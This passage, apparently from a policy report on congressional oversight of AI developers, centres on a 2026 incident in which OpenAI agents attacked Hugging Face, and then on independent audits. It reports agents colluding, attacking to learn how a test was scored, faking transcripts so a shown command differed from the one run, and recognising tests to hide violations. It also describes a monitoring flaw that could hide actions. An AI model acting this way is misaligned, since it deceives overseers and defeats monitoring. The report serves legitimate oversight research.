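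OpenAI disputes the accusation that it has been uncooperative. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a company statement that lists OpenAI's technical report, the independent report and its warnings to affected organizations. The company also promised to keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested either side's account.

The lawsuit may produce more evidence than the subpoenas did. Each side in a civil case can usually demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and the judge can penalize a party that refuses. Some of that evidence may stay confidential, but members of Congress can read whatever the parties file publicly.

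The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent its own subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency confirmed the report but would not comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC wants records of safety incidents and safeguards, and reportedly plans to take testimony from both companies' top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

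Federal law allows the commission to give such records to a congressional committee that asks for them, although the commission must tell the company about a request for confidential material. The commission may have political reasons to withhold the records, because its chairman also sits on a White House AI task force.

### Where the answers came from

The table shows the best public answers to some of the main questions, and who supplied them.

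| Question | Answer by early December 2026 | Who supplied it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI notice the attack? | Days after it began, when it was already over | Journalists at Reuters | Insurance Journal |
| Were there earlier signs? | Agents reached the internet on 26 May, and OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's and outside investigators' reports | Casar |
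| How many agents took part? | About 700, out of some 1,200 that had been communicating | METR and Redwood Research | MeriTalk |
| Did agents hide their actions? | Yes, with faked records in about 7% of the transcripts examined | METR and Redwood Research | MeriTalk |
| What did they take from Hugging Face's customers? | They got into five datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests | Hugging Face | IBTimes UK |
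| Where else did agents communicate? | On an abandoned German website, among other places | Researchers outside OpenAI's inquiry | Blumenthal |
| Did anyone warn OpenAI? | Two employees reportedly did, months earlier | Journalists at The New York Times | Constantin |
| How often had OpenAI lost control of agents? | More than 80 times | OpenAI, to California's investigators | California Attorney General |
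| How had OpenAI classified the models' dangers? | It had not answered by 2 September | Nobody | Casar |
| What do the full logs show? | OpenAI did not provide them to Casar | Nobody | The Next Web |

None of the answers in the table came from Congress's letters, though the letters may have encouraged OpenAI to publish more in August. They were more useful as a public list of unanswered questions. Outsiders could check each new disclosure against Casar's questions, and Casar could point out in his later letter that OpenAI had not mentioned the employees' warnings.

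More of the information came originally from OpenAI than the table shows, because METR and Redwood worked from the company's records. But Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents from its own systems, so OpenAI could not have controlled all the information about the incident even if it had published nothing.

### How this compares with government secrecy

OpenAI disclosed much more than the CIA or the Pentagon usually does after a failure. Within about six weeks of the attack, the company had published a detailed report and let outside investigators examine some of its records. The Senate Intelligence Committee needed more than five years to publish a summary of its study of CIA detention, and in October 2026 the Pentagon would not let a senator see a damaged air base.

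But OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack secret, because Hugging Face had announced it first. In Ronald Dye's disclosure model, a company can withhold bad news when outsiders are unsure whether it has any information to disclose. After 16 July everyone knew that evidence existed, so silence from OpenAI would have looked terrible. An escape that harms nobody outside the company is easier to keep quiet, which may be one reason why OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents.

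OpenAI also controlled what outsiders could see, as the CIA did when it decided which files Senate staff could read. The company chose the outside investigators, limited the period and the records they could examine, and redacted its own report. OpenAI may have had good reasons for these limits, but members of Congress had no way to check them.

There are sound arguments against publishing the logs. Criminals can use a record of a successful attack to repeat it, and the record may describe unfixed software flaws. Casar himself asked in his letter whether users of the affected software were still exposed. The logs might also contain passwords or other companies' data, and future models trained on them could learn how to avoid detection. OpenAI argues that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Lawsuits were also likely, so OpenAI's lawyers had reason to fear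 that anything it told Congress would become evidence in court.

Most of these arguments are against publishing the logs and don't apply to letting a committee's technical staff read them in a secure room. Casar asked OpenAI to release them publicly, which made his request easier to refuse. The committee in the invented missile case learned more about the minister's motives by asking for less, and a congressional committee could do the same here. OpenAI could answer some of the remaining questions without a secure room, such as how many escapes there were or when it classified a model as dangerous, because the answers would be of little use to a hacker.

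Members of Congress also have less informal influence over OpenAI than over a government agency. An agency that ignores a letter may face consequences at its next budget hearing, but OpenAI's income comes mainly from customers and investors. The company still has reasons to avoid a public fight with Congress. Insurance Journal describes it as preparing to go public, and investors will want to know how many more incidents there may be.

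### What changes in January

Most of the members who wrote to OpenAI had no power to issue a subpoena. Casar and his co-signers were in the House minority, and Blumenthal was in the Senate minority. Ogles and Hawley were in the majority and could have sought subpoenas through their committees, but they began with voluntary requests.

That changes in January, when Democrats take over with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on the party's oversight agenda. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, and Ramirez wants to chair an oversight subcommittee on Homeland Security, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Blumenthal has been the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which investigated Backpage,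 and could become its chair. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so his investigation will continue only if his successor wants it to.

The earlier letters will not become binding in January, so a committee will have to issue a subpoena, which OpenAI may negotiate over or resist. If OpenAI resisted as long as Backpage did, a subpoena issued in January would lead to a court order in November 2027, sixteen months after the attack. Because OpenAI has already deactivated one of the models involved, a committee that wants the logs should ask the company now to preserve them. Any member can make that request by letter.

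Congress can move faster when the majority wants to. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republican-led House committees scheduled an interview with Huang for 1 December, less than five weeks after the report.

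## Could independent auditors supply what developers hold back?

Casar asked OpenAI for logs that no congressional office could have read without help. The three outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. If the average was 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all.

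A legislature could rely on an independent auditor, an outside expert who examines a developer's systems and records and reports the conclusions. The auditor can read secrets without publishing them, which addresses developers' main objection to disclosure. Companies already show confidential accounts to financial auditors on these terms. But legislators who rely on an auditor's conclusions need to know what the auditor saw and who could edit the report.

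### How much an auditor can see

With the most limited access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. With more access, the auditor can see some of its internal calculations, such as the probability of each possible next word. Full access covers everything inside the model, including the numbers set during training. To learn how the company behaves, an auditor needs training records, reports of past incidents, interviews and staff messages, because access to the model doesn't reveal this.

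Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels". They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Time | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed models, and anything the company hides |
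| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records and interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Full access to all models, and to staff messages about safety | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Constant monitoring, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

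Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 at the earliest. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have relevant experience and something to gain from more audits.

They also argue that auditors should examine whole companies, because an audit of one low-risk product can miss a riskier model elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release, so an audit of its public products would have missed that model.

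### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI let outsiders study the attack. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, up from the two days originally planned for late July. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and, on the last visit, gave them a much fuller set of 1,196.

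The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. That question could shift blame away from the company, but it was fair because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be hacked in the required way.

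The agreement excluded from the investigation much of what a legislator would want to know, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good.

Accounts differ on the period OpenAI set for the investigation. METR's report gives it as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary on Redwood's website, gives it as 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

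The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not test what the main model would do in other circumstances because they could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the inquiry. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report. METR stated that any other removal important to the conclusions was disclosed in the report. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

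Even on these terms, the investigators learned a good deal. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. When the attack began, more than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in, though they realized it was outside their task.

The investigators were less sure of the details because they had relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

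METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about this.

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. With access to internal code, they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the fixes. Only a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received was made public.

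### What access buys

Developers resist giving auditors deep access, so it helps to know when auditors can manage without it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small AI programs to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model each program could see, how many of the model's answers it got, and the program's own size, which represented the auditor's computing power. The deepest access included the model's "hidden layers", the stages of calculation between its input and output.

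| Auditor's task | Models audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 answers per estimate | More data and computing power |
| Detect that a developer has swapped in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 questions per model | Access |
| Detect that a chatbot is lying | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 example conversations | Access to one hidden layer |

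In the first task, collecting more answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing program was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between two groups is a property of the model's answers, which an auditor can see from outside.

Goyal and colleagues scored the other two tasks by how often the auditing program rates a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. When the program had access only to the answers, it scored about 0.5 at spotting swapped ones, regardless of how much data or computing power it had. Full access raised the average to roughly 0.69, so the program still ranked about three pairs in ten the wrong way round.

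More data could partly make up for limited access to a model when detecting lies. Without access to hidden layers, the program reached 0.90 after 3,000 conversations. With access to one hidden layer it reached 0.92 after 100, and with both it reached 0.98. If a developer will not open up its model, a committee could bargain for more queries and free computing power for the auditor. That may be enough for some questions, but not for detecting swapped answers.

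The classifiers are tiny, each taking five numbers as input and having fewer than 900 adjustable values. They show that an auditor who sees only a model's answers may be unable to detect a well-chosen false one, and the same reasoning should apply to larger models. They can't show how much access an auditor would need to audit a frontier model.

The language models are closer to what a real auditor would examine, but their results depended heavily on the kind of lie. Programs that scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on others, and more data often made this worse. The study's contour charts also make the results look better because they show the best of 64 runs. A real auditor, who does not already know which answers are lies, could not tell which run was best.

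### When the model recognises the test

Even if an honest developer gives an auditor everything, test results can mislead them both when the model recognises tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. In 1,000 tests, the developer will see about 20 violations. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the count falls to about five. The developer could then sincerely announce that violations had fallen by three-quarters, even though the model still broke the rules in 10% of real tasks.

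OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research encountered this problem in 2025 when they trained a model called o3 to think through rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the model's rate of covert actions, such as withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But covert actions increased when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the model's reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to recognise tests.

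The OpenAI agents of July 2026 knew they were being tested and tried to work out what the scorer would check. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In one trial, an agent's transcript showed a harmless command while a different one ran. METR found only small experiments like this, but could not rule out subtler fakes. Such fakes would deceive a developer that trusted the transcripts, as well as its auditor.

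The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. So auditors have good reason to ask for a model's reasoning as well as its actions. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. But Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), warned that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

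### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

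Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But in the summer review of its monitoring system, METR and Redwood had agreed to terms that stopped them from disclosing redactions independently.

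The companies reasonably fear that evaluators working in their offices will carry secrets to rivals, but a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. On intellectual property grounds, OpenAI removed from METR's report details of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Those details might help outsiders judge whether the next model will behave the same way.

Evaluators also have sound reasons to withhold some information. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil a test, while reporting a study's uncertainties and limits. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini without revealing the questions to Google or seeing the model's inner workings. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the results went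 to Google in confidence and that nobody published a safety score. Better technology for protecting both sides' secrets can therefore still leave legislators without the results.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

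Within three weeks the two sides were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole scope of the assessment as "part of a model's training", according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, a safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report could still help a committee if Apollo listed the records it had requested but not received, because the committee could then subpoena them.

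### Depending on the company for access and pay

OpenAI can end its arrangement with Apollo or choose a different evaluator next time, and no general American law in force requires it to give outside evaluators access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Employees may be cautious too. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

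An auditor paid by the company it audits has a further reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay. By their estimates, the cost of yearly level 2 audits of five developers would start at about $5 million. Congress could easily afford that, but access to the developers is harder to obtain.

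More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader on the forum LessWrong suggests requiring developers by law to accept investigations after serious incidents. The model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes without letting airlines choose its questions or edit its reports.

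### Would a legislature see the findings?

Few proposals consider what legislators would receive. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to a company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators, while everyone else might get a summary. Under the September White House accord, auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's board.

The FRONTIER Act would require annual outside audits, as PolicyRisk notes, but its yearly incident report to Congress would be anonymous. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must normally have independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying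 what that means.

A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closest to supplying what developers hold back. It would have the Energy Department offer standardized and classified tests of AI systems, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and updates at least yearly after that, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, but these are not the same as test results for a particular model.

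None of these proposals would routinely send an auditor's full findings on a named developer to a legislature. A committee could try to subpoena them, perhaps starting with OpenAI's 61-page report on its monitoring system. But if committees often published the findings they obtained, developers might hire fewer auditors unless the law required audits.

### Government testers and a legislature's own experts

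Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, and they can use classified information that most private auditors cannot see. But they may lack the power to require a test. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to rely on OpenAI's own tests.

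The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose findings reach Congress through the executive branch, may also depend on developers for its methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework under which the center would work with the companies it evaluates to develop measures of danger that are still missing.

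Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice. The office had a board with equal numbers from each party, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office now has a science and technology team, but it has a legal right to records only from federal agencies and some of their contractors. To get records from other companies, a committee would have to pair such experts with its own subpoena power.

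A small congressional team could check an auditor's methods, tell members which records to demand, and read logs in a secure room after a serious incident, though it could not test every new model. METR's inquiry took only three people, but they also needed $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided. Congress would have to pay for computing as well as salaries to avoid depending on the company under investigation. The team could also run an openly available model on its own machines to avoid using a developer's AI to read the evidence against that developer.
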